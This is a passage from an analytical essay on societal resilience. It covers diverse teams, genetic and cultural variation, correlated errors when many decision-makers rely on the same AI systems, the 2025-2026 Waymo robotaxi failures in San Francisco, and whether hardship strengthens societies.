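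In these simulations, variety helps most when past success is a poor guide and there are many possible approaches. Those conditions seem to describe a novel crisis, in which experts have little relevant experience. But the simulations are only suggestive, because *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* finds that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability. Tests on people have also had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes work by Krause and colleagues in which diversity beat ability when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

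Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that the theorem rarely applies literally, but that "baton-passing", in which one person takes over where another is stuck, happens in many more situations than the theorem covers. Barrett argues that baton-passing can even help people who are bargaining and have different values.

### Variation in genes and cultures

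In *Enhancing the Species* (2012), the bioethicist Chris Gyngell uses an argument much like the insurance one to explain how human variation helps the species persist. He starts with the peppered moth. Before the Industrial Revolution, most of these moths in England were pale, which hid them from birds on pale bark. Turning the few dark moths pale would have made each of them safer. Then soot blackened the trees, birds caught more of the pale moths, and the dark form spread. Without the dark moths, the population would have been at greater risk of extinction.

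Gyngell concludes that what is best for each individual can be bad for the population, and worries that parents' use of genetic engineering could have this effect. If they all chose the immune genes that work best against today's diseases, a new disease might threaten everyone. Powell (2010), in *The Evolutionary Biological Implications of Human Genetic Engineering*, thought the fear of a genetic monoculture was misplaced because parents have different ideas of a good life. Gyngell answers that parents would disagree much less about what makes a good immune system.

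But Gyngell does not think more variation is always better. A population has to try new traits and keep those that already work, and the right balance depends on the trait. Variation in immune genes is useful because diseases keep changing, whereas variation in the genes cells need to produce energy would mostly do harm. Variation also helps only if successful traits can spread. Among people they spread largely through culture, which is much faster than inheritance.

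However, the survival of the species is a low standard for a society. Gyngell notes that plague killed about 30% of Europe's people within a few years in the 14th century, and that resistance genes took hundreds of years to become widespread. Humanity survived, but that did not help towns that had lost their bakers and priests. Gyngell also suggests that humanity needs different kinds of minds, but bases this partly on Page's work, so the dispute over diverse teams applies to that part of the argument too.

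The economist Robin Hanson argues from evolutionary reasoning that some norms are hard to vary within a culture, because people expect nearly everyone around them to follow the same ones. If such a norm is harmful, selection corrects it mainly when that culture declines and others grow. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises the premise as the claim that evolution between cultures matters more than evolution within them. Hanson argues that this process has weakened as hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones and then, at least among elites, a single world culture. He adds that wealth and peace mean cultures hardly ever die out, while activists keep changing norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

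Having more cultures might make it less likely that every culture adopts the same ruinous norm. If ten cultures each had a 10% chance of adopting such a norm, and their choices were independent, the chance that all ten would adopt it would be one in ten billion, compared with 10% for a single world culture. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson is pessimistic about a remedy, because even if small groups that doubled fast enough took over the world, they would form a new monoculture and start to drift in turn.

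Hanson's argument has two weaknesses. First, an "adaptive" norm, meaning one that helps a culture last and spread, may not be a good one. A norm of conquering the neighbours might be very adaptive. Hanson replies that a culture has to survive to achieve anything else in the long term, but that shows only that survival is necessary, not that it is enough. Second, the argument underrates learning. A government can copy another country's flood defences before it has a deadly flood itself. Copying still requires countries to try different things, so it supports Hanson's preference for variety, but it works with far fewer cultures than selection needs and doesn't require any of them to die out.

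### Slower decisions and lower trust

Drawing on different approaches takes time, which is scarce in a crisis. *Making better decisions in groups* contrasts people who refine the first solution that comes to mind with people who explore many. The explorers are less likely to settle for a poor solution but may act too late. *The more the merrier?* adds that the need to coordinate holds larger teams back more. The solvers in Hong and Page's model have neither problem, because they always agree which of two solutions is better and pass it on without misunderstanding. Real organisations may disagree about what they are trying to achieve, as the two New York departments did in 2001 when they quarrelled over how to wash down trucks.

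This drawback is smaller if people develop different options before the emergency. For example, a city can ask rival teams to draw up evacuation plans in advance, then have one person choose between them when the emergency happens.

A different worry is that people in diverse places trust each other less. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 2007 that people in ethnically diverse areas "hunker down" and withdraw even from members of their own group. Ethnic diversity is not one of the four kinds above, although it may bring differences in language, values or ways of life. Democratic Audit's *Care is required when making assertions* describes an earlier review that found about as many studies for Putnam's claim as against it.

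Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov (2020), in *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust*, combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies and found a statistically clear but small negative relationship between ethnic diversity and social trust. The partial correlation, which allows for the other factors each study measured, was −0.0256 (standard error 0.0044). Only about 5 to 10% of the variation in trust lies between places, so the correlation would reach only about −0.32 even if ethnic diversity explained all of that variation. By the paper's rough calculation, diversity explains less than 1% of the differences in trust between places.

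The link between diversity and lower trust was about twice as strong for trust in neighbours as for trust in strangers, and nearly three times as strong when researchers measured diversity in the neighbourhood instead of the whole country. This is a concern for crisis response because neighbours carry out many disaster rescues. But most of the studies compared places at a single time, and people who trust others less may have moved to diverse areas for other reasons, such as cheap housing. A survey answer about trust also may not predict whether someone would help dig out a neighbour.

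Lower trust would weaken the insurance argument most, because the fishers have to give more than two-fifths of their output in a wet year to people who live differently. They are more likely to do so if a tax system or an old custom requires it than if each transfer depends on goodwill. A society with diverse ways of life therefore seems to need at least one institution that everyone shares.

### Which differences matter, and to whom

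The case for diverse skills is the strongest, because it follows from Ashby's law with few extra assumptions and because differences in skill do little to reduce trust. The case for diverse institutions is also well supported where they can fail separately and still help each other, as hospitals on different power supplies can. Diverse ways of thinking probably help with unfamiliar problems if there is time to combine them. The case for diverse values is weaker. People with different ways of life can help each other when a crisis hits some of them harder than others, but they may hold much the same values, and disagreement about goals slows a group down most.

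In all these arguments, differences matter because of what they do for the group. If wet years became common enough, the insurance argument would support getting rid of the herders. Gyngell accepts that protecting the species might mean preventing parents from choosing the genes most likely to keep their children healthy. A child might then fall ill to keep the population varied, which looks like using the child merely as a means.

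The objection is weaker when people choose their differences for their own reasons. A herder who likes herding protects the fishers as a side effect, and in a dry year the fishers have a reason to be grateful. Pooling also weakens the objection, because those who bear the loss in a bad year share in the group's gains. But neither point gives a reason to protect a minority whose way of life is never useful to anyone else. That reason has to come from the minority's own interests and rights, or from a political principle that protects different ideals whether or not they are useful.

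## What happens when many people rely on the same AI systems

A shared AI system can cause correlated failure, in which many decision-makers go wrong at once for the same reason. Fishers and herders can protect each other only if their bad years come at different times. Towns that follow the same AI system may lose this kind of protection, even if their people and customs stay as varied as before.

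Suppose 100 towns each have to decide whether to evacuate before a storm, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. The towns could decide independently, or all follow one AI system that also errs 10% of the time. They could also split into five groups of 20, with each group following a different AI system and the systems erring independently.

| | Independent towns | Five systems | One system |
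|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of towns that err | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that 20 or more err | 0.2% | 41% | 10% |
| Chance that 60 or more err | Almost zero | 0.9% | 10% |
| Chance that all 100 err | Almost zero | 0.001% | 10% |

The average is the same in every column, so a yearly count of mistakes would not show the difference. Using five systems instead of one makes a total failure extremely rare but a failure of 20 towns four times as common. Five systems are safer if the remaining towns can rescue 20 towns but not 60.

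A shared system may also be more accurate than the people it replaces. If it erred only 2% of the time, an average of two towns per storm would make the wrong decision instead of ten. Independent decisions would then be better only if 100 towns failing together did more than five times as much harm as the same number failing in separate storms. That is possible, because if all 100 towns flooded at once, there would be no dry towns nearby to send boats and beds, as there would be if only ten flooded.

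### When a better tool makes everyone worse off

Sharing a system can also do harm outside a crisis. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. Recruiters make mistakes independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

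Suppose there are three candidates and only one would do the job well. A recruiter ranks that person first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 61% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is as follows:

| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
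| **This firm uses a recruiter** | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each firm has a better chance of hiring the good candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each has a 43.9% chance instead of the 44.2% it could have had. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the good candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second recruiter would have judged the candidates independently. The good candidate is most likely to be hired when one firm uses a recruiter and the other uses the algorithm.

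Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this trap can arise at any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's first choice is still better on average than its second. The second is that a firm hiring second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

The loss from sharing an algorithm is often small. In one example, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. A sufficiently accurate algorithm removes the loss, and under some ranking models sharing does no harm.

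A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), puts a limit on how bad the trap can be. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) It proves that when any number of firms choose selfishly among any number of sources of advice, the total value of the people they hire is always at least half of the best achievable. The proof requires, roughly, that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If there is no limit on how biased the sources can be, the loss can be arbitrarily large. An AI system might well fail to meet the ranking condition in an emergency unlike anything in its training.

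### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

Firms or towns could avoid these problems by using different AI systems, provided the systems make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, covering 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

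Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A city using one model as a backup for the other would have had little added protection against errors.

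These figures may overstate the problem because they compare the models' agreement with random choice rather than with human test-takers, who also find some wrong answers tempting. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the agreement, because two models that both gave the correct answer would count as making the same error.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They use a formula that separates accuracy from similarity:

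both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. If each model errs 10% of the time, both are wrong together 1% of the time when ρ is 0 and 10% of the time when ρ is 1.

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read the internal activity of 15 models. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. For two models with 10% error rates, choosing them from different families instead of the same one would reduce how often both are wrong only from 4.2% to 3.3%. In the study's data, using different families reduced how often models accepted the same false claim from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

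Better accuracy can outweigh a rise in the correlation between two models' errors. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.26, both are wrong at once 3.3% of the time, and the second model catches 67% of the first one's errors. If both error rates fell to 5% while the correlation rose to 0.6, both would be wrong at once only 3.1% of the time, but the second model would catch only 38% of the first one's errors. As AI improves, people may see fewer mistakes while a second AI becomes less useful as a check on those that remain.

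Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, almost everyone would have got at least one interview. Random ranking is a weak comparison, though, because good recruiters working independently would also reject the same unqualified people. Shared errors would matter more in disaster relief, where a household that every agency's system wrongly ranked low might get no help.

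### Whether AI makes ideas more alike

Many requests to AI, such as asking for a plan, have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared time to a river, and less often to a weaver.

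Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. In their comparison, even answers that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72. This accounts for much, but not all, of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues found, since scores above 0.8 were two to three times as common in the original data as among answers with different ideas.

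Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 15 newer models. They found many minor themes, but 80.5% of the answers still used a river. Neither paper asked people for metaphors, so we cannot tell from these results whether people would be more original. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared AI with people on creative tasks and found that AI answers resembled each other much more than human answers did.

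The evidence therefore supports a real effect, but a smaller one than the name "hivemind" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers just by changing the prompt, though this helps only if people do it. The effect on emergency planning is uncertain. A hundred towns asking AI for evacuation plans would each describe their own roads and rivers, so their plans would differ more than metaphors do. But if the models all tended to leave out the same option, such as evacuating by boat, many towns might never consider it.

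### Herding in financial markets

Correlated decisions are an old problem in finance. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who compared lenders' increasingly similar ways of judging credit to a single crop vulnerable to an unforeseen pest. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in 2024 that if many firms used the same AI models and data, they could trade and lend in more similar ways, which might deepen a crash.

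Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee reported more reassuring results in a 2025 Federal Reserve working paper. They had AI agents take part in a trading experiment that earlier researchers had run with people. Traders act in turn, and each has a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The AI agents relied more on their own hints than people had, and followed the crowd less.

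This result is compatible with the regulators' worry, because the experiment gave each trader their own hint and tested whether they copied each other. If a thousand funds gave the same public news to the same model, they might all sell at once without copying each other. AI could therefore reduce panics that spread by imitation but make funds more likely to react to the same news in the same way.

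### San Francisco's robotaxis

The clearest real example of many machines having problems at the same time is the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, which cut power to about 130,000 customers. According to The Voice of San Francisco, just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars operated adequately at first, but by evening a backlog of their requests for human confirmation was growing. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants.

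A small staff can support a large fleet when cars need help at different times. In the blackout, hundreds of cars had the same reason to request help at once. Waits soon grow long when requests arrive even modestly faster than staff can answer them. For example, if 60 requests arrive each minute and staff can answer 50, 300 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the last in line will wait another six minutes. Meanwhile, each stopped car may block others.

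A staff shortage may not fully explain the backlog. The fleet crossed 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute if spread evenly over 11 hours. Seventy assistants could probably have handled requests at that steady rate if all of them had been free. Either the requests came in bursts, as Waymo says, or many assistants were off duty or helping cars elsewhere, or the company managed the queue badly.

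The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspected that poor queue management contributed to the jams, because he had seen it elsewhere in the industry. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car separately.

The city's emergency staff had trouble reaching the company too. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the mayor had to contact Waymo's executives himself, and that city crews moved some of the stalled cars. The head of the emergency department said her staff had become "a default roadside assistance" for the company. In effect, Waymo was relying on firefighters and police whom the city needed to respond to the blackout.

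Robotaxis caused only part of the disruption that day. The city's trains also reduced service, Axios reported, and human drivers were stuck in the same traffic. A Waymo manager told the hearing in March that, in San Francisco, the company's cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. If that figure is right, the fleet could be much safer on average and still make a rare emergency worse, like the accurate system shared by 100 towns.

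The rule that stopped the cars was reasonable for any one of them, since waiting a few seconds at a dark junction to check that it is safe does no harm. Human drivers vary in caution, so some would have gone ahead. But hundreds of cars followed the same cautious rule, and there were only enough staff for an ordinary day, so the cars blocked streets even though no single car made a serious mistake.

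### Whether the repairs worked

An operator can correct every copy of a shared system at once, whereas a city would have to retrain its human drivers one at a time. If a problem appears in one town first, engineers can fix it before it reaches the other 99. This is a strong argument for shared systems. Within days of the blackout, for example, Waymo began updating its whole fleet to cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out.

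A quick repair helps much less when a problem affects everyone at once. Waymo's cars had handled smaller outages well, which gave little warning of what a large one would do. Updating every car at once also spreads any mistake in the update to every car. For instance, an update that makes cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out might make them respond badly where a police officer is directing traffic by hand.

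California also tried to repair the system through regulation, adopting new rules in April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, give them access to a manual override, and direct their cars out of a closed emergency zone within two minutes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, the emergency provisions came into force on 1 July.

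Three days later, crowds leaving the 4 July fireworks overwhelmed the roads around the Presidio, a large park in the north of the city. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck, and some ran out of power and needed towing. Many people in the area lost phone service. Philip Koopman, the self-driving safety specialist who had commented on the blackout, said that a car without communications cannot get help and a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once.

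The December repair probably made little difference that night, because it dealt with dark traffic lights but the cars were stuck in traffic. The underlying weakness was the same, though, since many cars needed help at once and few people were available to give it. Services run by people also struggled, and the city's transport agency apologised for its own failures.

Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for tougher standards. His letter cited reports that the manual overrides "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). He wanted a working override and proof that fleets could handle large incidents. If the reports are accurate, the new rules' required human fallback was in place but failed when people needed it. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking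 first responders (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, including three that entered the same closure on Highway 101. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that, according to the regulator, the problem had recurred despite corrective actions. This recurrence is evidence that companies cannot reliably repair a shared system. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

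After Waymo was banned from California freeways, it stopped its freeway service in every market. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in the state. A shared fault can therefore interrupt service in cities where nothing has gone wrong, though stopping service everywhere also protects those cities if the fault would eventually have appeared there too.

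The storm of 18 November was a more mixed case. The Machine Record, an online register of robot incidents, reports in *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* that Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere, and the company suspended service at about 11 a.m. Before the next storm, it suspended service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, while the city was preparing for floods. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the mayor welcomed the decision.

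Waymo had become better at taking its cars off the road in an emergency. During the December blackout, it kept the service running into the evening, partly so that passengers could finish their trips and partly because the power company's estimates for restoring electricity were too optimistic. Eleven months later, it suspended service before the flooding began. It is less clear whether the cars can now handle a citywide blackout, because neither the fireworks nor the floods tested whether that problem had been fixed.

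Withdrawing the robotaxi fleet is a good solution only while a city can manage without it. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that during a major event an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital. In 2026 that technician could usually drive, take a bus or ask a neighbour for a lift. If most residents had given up their cars and few people still drove for a living, suspending the robotaxis before a flood would leave many residents with no way out. Smith notes that in 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended studying this risk, including how a loss of skills or labour might affect evacuations.

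## Whether hardship makes societies more resilient

If San Franciscans gave up driving, they would be less able than their parents to leave during a flood that stopped the robotaxis. An old and popular theory makes the much broader claim that comfort makes whole peoples weak and hard times make them strong. The theory tends to treat hardship, friction and training as the same thing.

Hardship is serious adversity, such as loss, danger or deprivation. Friction is effort, delay or resistance, whether or not it is unpleasant. Training is practice that people take on deliberately and can stop. A nurse who works out drug doses by hand experiences friction. When her hospital rehearses for a flood, she is training. If a flood destroys her house, she suffers hardship. She might learn something from each of these, but only the hardship does her serious harm.

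The theory also combines three claims: that hardship strengthens individuals, that it strengthens societies, and that removing it weakens them. Each could be true without the others. A flood might leave most survivors worse off but still lead the town to move its hospital to higher ground. And even if hardship does make people tougher, something gentler might do the same, so removing hardship would not necessarily weaken them.

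### People with some adversity behind them

The best-known evidence about individuals comes from *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (Seery, Holman and Silver, 2010), which used a survey of 2,398 American adults. The researchers asked participants which of 37 bad events they had been through, including serious illness, assault, bereavement and natural disaster, and then followed participants' mental health and life satisfaction from 2002 to 2004.

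People who had been through a few of these events reported less distress and higher life satisfaction than people who had been through many or none. Recent bad events also affected them least.

Seery and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Richard Dienstbier's theory of "toughening", which holds that people who face limited stress and then have time to recover come to see such situations as manageable and cope better with later ones, even of a different kind. People under constant stress have no time to recover, and sheltered people never get the practice. In experiments consistent with the theory, young monkeys that researchers had occasionally stressed coped better with new stressors than monkeys without that experience. *What Doesn’t Kill You Makes You Stronger* describes later laboratory work in which people with moderate past adversity gave lower pain ratings in a standard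 test with very cold water.

The survey shows only a correlation. Some people may report no bad events because they have few close relatives to lose, and loneliness could itself lower their life satisfaction. Others may have forgotten such events. The survey also could not include people who had died from their adversity, and it probably missed many people in prison or on the street because the company recruited households by telephone.

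*The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course* reports that people who have been through more bad events are more likely to have symptoms of depression and are less satisfied with life. This can be true even if people with no adversity do worse than people with a little. Seery and colleagues point out that researchers who find the worst outcomes among people with high adversity may not go on to check for this.

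People's own reports that a trauma made them stronger are weak evidence that it did. Frazier and colleagues tested such reports in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* (2009). They assessed students twice, two months apart, and 122 of the students reported a traumatic event in between. The growth these students reported was mostly unrelated to the change in their scores. Those who reported more growth also tended to have become more distressed.

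*Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) combined 122 studies that had measured people repeatedly instead of asking them to recall how they had changed. Self-esteem, relationships and sense of mastery tended to improve after bad events. But they also improved after good events, and the paper found no general evidence that bad events had a stronger effect. In most of the studies with a control group, people who had been through the event did not differ significantly from people who had not, so some of the gains may be ordinary maturing.

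These findings weaken the popular belief more than they weaken the results of Seery and colleagues, who measured people's well-being without asking them whether adversity had improved it. It is still plausible that a little adversity helps some people bear later adversity. But none of these studies tested how well anyone handled an emergency, and someone who recovers quickly from a bereavement may not know how to restart a water pump.

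### Prehistoric populations

Even if a little adversity helps individuals, a society cannot easily give everyone the right amount. Suppose a flood raises the capability of 70 of a town's 100 residents by 2 points each and lowers that of the other 30 by 10 points each. Average capability falls by 1.6 points, although most residents could truthfully say that the flood had made them stronger.

A society might still gain as a whole, for instance by changing its crops or its buildings. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, looked for such gains in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, assuming that more dated remains from a period mean more people or more activity. They counted a downturn wherever this measure fell clearly below the growth a statistical model predicted. They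 found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years.

They scored each downturn on how well the population held up ("resistance") and how fully it had recovered by the end ("resilience", a narrower meaning than the one used so far):

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Here b is the population measure at the start of the downturn, x is its lowest point and e is its level at the end. If a population falls from 100 to 60 and then recovers to 90, its resistance is 0.43 and its resilience is 0.6. Resilience is 1 for a full recovery and 0 for no recovery.

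Populations that had more frequent downturns did better on both resistance and resilience. Frequency accounted for about 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience. Riris and colleagues suggest that downturns gave people a chance to learn about their land and pass on what worked, but they call this speculation.

Part of this result could come from how the researchers measured frequency. They divided each downturn's place in its region's sequence by how long that downturn lasted. A region's third downturn therefore counts as 30 per thousand years if it lasted a century but as 5 if it lasted six centuries, even though people had been through two earlier downturns in both cases. A population has less time to fall in a short downturn, so we would expect short downturns to look both frequent and shallow even if nobody had learned anything. Later downturns also count as more frequent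 because they have higher sequence numbers, and later societies might look more resilient because they had better tools or food stores.

The resilience score also ranks some of the best recoveries among the worst, because a population that ends a downturn far above its starting level gets a negative score. This happened 11 times in central China, Korea and the Caribbean.

The study also cannot compare populations that suffered downturns with populations that avoided them, because it included only regions where earlier researchers had found downturns. Its method counts downturns, so it misses people who absorbed a shock without declining. *Bucking the trend* (Plunkett and Swindles, 2022), for example, describes a remote upland site in the north of Ireland that people occupied for long periods through the climate swings of the last thousand years. For 65 of the 154 downturns in the study, there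 was no clear evidence of a cause.

Farming and herding societies had more frequent downturns than several other kinds of society, and Riris and colleagues describe them as both more vulnerable and more resilient. But a society that recovers well because it has often declined is not obviously better off than one that rarely declines. The downturns were also long enough that many of the people who suffered would have died before any recovery.

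### Small fires and large ones

The ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished resilience from stability. He and the conservation biologist Gary Meffe later argued, in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (1996), that managers who suppress natural variation often succeed for years while making the system less able to absorb a shock.

Forest fires are the standard example. In some dry pine forests, regular small fires burn the needles, dead branches and young trees on the ground, while older trees with thick bark survive. If crews put out every small fire, this fuel builds up, and the young trees grow tall enough to carry flames into the treetops. Eventually a fire starts on a hot, windy day when crews cannot stop it, and it kills the old trees too. If fuel builds up by one unit a year, a fire every ten years burns ten units, but a fire after a century without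 one can burn a hundred. By then people may also have built houses among the trees because the forest seemed safe.

This mechanism requires something that builds up during calm periods, such as fuel in a forest or houses behind a flood wall. Many hardships involve no such buildup. Railings on a bridge, for example, prevent falls without making a larger number of falls likely later. Some forests do not fit the pattern either, because they naturally burn only once in a century or more, in fires that kill most of the trees.

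Evidence from ecology is mixed. Cole, Bhagwat and Willis (2014), in *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance*, found that tropical forests recovered faster where disturbances had been more frequent over the long term. They caution that modern damage by people often differs greatly from the disturbances that forests adapted to. Riris and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cant and others, which found that recent exposure to a variable environment did not determine how resilient natural populations were.

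Even where the mechanism does apply, people may be able to remove the danger without accepting the harm. Foresters, for example, can burn off the fuel on cool, damp days. If islanders keep measles out for decades without vaccinating anyone, more and more people lack immunity, and the outbreak is larger when the virus arrives. Vaccination would make them immune without their having to catch the disease.

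### Nomads, cities and empires

Historians argued that hardship strengthens societies long before anyone could test the claim. Ibn Khaldun (1332–1406), a North African scholar, argued in *Bedouins are closer to being good than sedentary people* and the chapter after it that desert nomads were braver than city people because of how they lived. He wrote that city people lived behind walls and entrusted their defence to a ruler and his militia. After generations, they no longer carried weapons, and dependence had become part of their character. When they travelled with nomads, they relied on the nomads even to find the way and the watering places.

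Ibn Khaldun's argument is more about delegation than suffering. In his account, nomads stayed brave because they kept guarding themselves. A city that made its residents take turns guarding its walls might have preserved some of that courage without the nomads' poverty.

Ibn Khaldun's theory of why dynasties rise and fall depends on *asabiyah*, the solidarity that makes people willing to die for each other. Conquest and wealth weaken it, and a more united group then takes over. The historian Bret Devereaux stresses in *Collections* (2020), an essay series on his blog ACOUP, that this solidarity comes from close association, not harsh conditions. He adds that Ibn Khaldun did not foresee rulers replacing clan loyalty with lasting institutions, as the Ottomans did soon after his death. Their empire survived until 1922.

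The British historian Arnold Toynbee argued that civilisations begin in unusually difficult conditions. In his *A Study of History*, the difficulty could be harsh land, a military defeat or frequent attacks on a frontier. The most stimulating challenge is neither too mild nor too severe, according to a passage reproduced in Academy of Achievement's *A Study of History*. Toynbee thought that Arctic life, for example, had left people no energy for further change, according to Time's *Education*.

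Toynbee's idea that societies do best under moderate challenge resembles the survey finding that some adversity is better than none or a lot. But Seery and colleagues counted bad events separately from how people were doing, while Toynbee judged how hard a challenge was by its outcome. If a people flourished, the challenge had been about right, and if they did not, it could have been too hard or too easy. He saw the swamps of ancient Mesopotamia as a challenge that people had to overcome. Devereaux counts the same region among the rich, densely settled lands where states first formed, and uses it as evidence against the idea that hard country produces strong societies.

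The modern version of the theory comes from the novelist G. Michael Hopf, who described a cycle in which hardship produces strong men, whose strength brings prosperity, and prosperity then produces weak men, who bring the hardship back. Devereaux calls this the "Fremen Mirage", after the desert warriors in the novel *Dune*. He tests it only on war, because its supporters judge societies mainly by how well they fight.

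Devereaux's main case is Rome. He counts seven successful invaders or groups of invaders between 390 BC and AD 476, against a much longer list of poorer peoples whom Rome defeated. Roman armies were often outnumbered, especially after the first emperor, Augustus, but they had better training and equipment. The Germanic peoples who eventually broke up the western empire had become more dangerous by copying Roman weapons and government. Roman complaints about luxury did not coincide with weakness either. The historian Sallust lamented Rome's moral decline in the first century BC, when the empire was still expanding and the fall of its western half was about five centuries away.

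The steppe nomads of Asia are the best evidence for the theory because they were formidable in war, but Devereaux attributes this to particular skills. They fought the same way they hunted, with bows from horseback, and travelled with the herds that fed them. Hunters in the nearby forests had harder lives but no herds or horses, and they were weaker in war. The nomads also held China less often than their reputation suggests. In Devereaux's timeline of 2,683 years, they controlled all of China for 98 years and part of the north for about 540.

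This rebuttal is convincing about conquest but less so about crises in general. A people might lose every war against Rome and still cope better than the Romans with a failed harvest. Rome's enemies also differed from it in wealth, size and government, so their defeats can't show the effect of hardship alone. Ordinary Roman farmers faced hardship too, so Rome is a poor example of a society without it.

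### Whether a society should keep its hardships

Even if some past adversity did make people more capable, it would not follow that a government should leave any poverty or disease in place. Most people would still go through serious adversity in a country that had abolished poverty, because parents die and friends fall ill.

Hardship also destroys the resources people need to cope. *Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience* cites a World Health Organization study of 21 countries in which early adversity, such as abuse or neglect, accounted for 29.8% of adult mental disorders. *Cumulative life course adversity, mental health, and cognition in the UK biobank* describes research linking accumulated adversity to poorer cognitive performance and less grey matter in brain regions involved in self-control. Poverty does more direct damage, since a family without savings may be unable to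 pay for transport out of a flooded city. A society that has just been through a famine faces the next crisis with weakened people and no food reserves.

The benefits of hardship, where they are real, seem to come from things that people can get in other ways. The steppe nomads had skills, Ibn Khaldun's Bedouins had practice in looking after themselves, and toughening requires only limited stress with time to recover. Training can provide much of this. Stress far milder than war may also help. Seery and colleagues cite a study in which people who had experienced stress at work as teenagers coped better with it as young adults.

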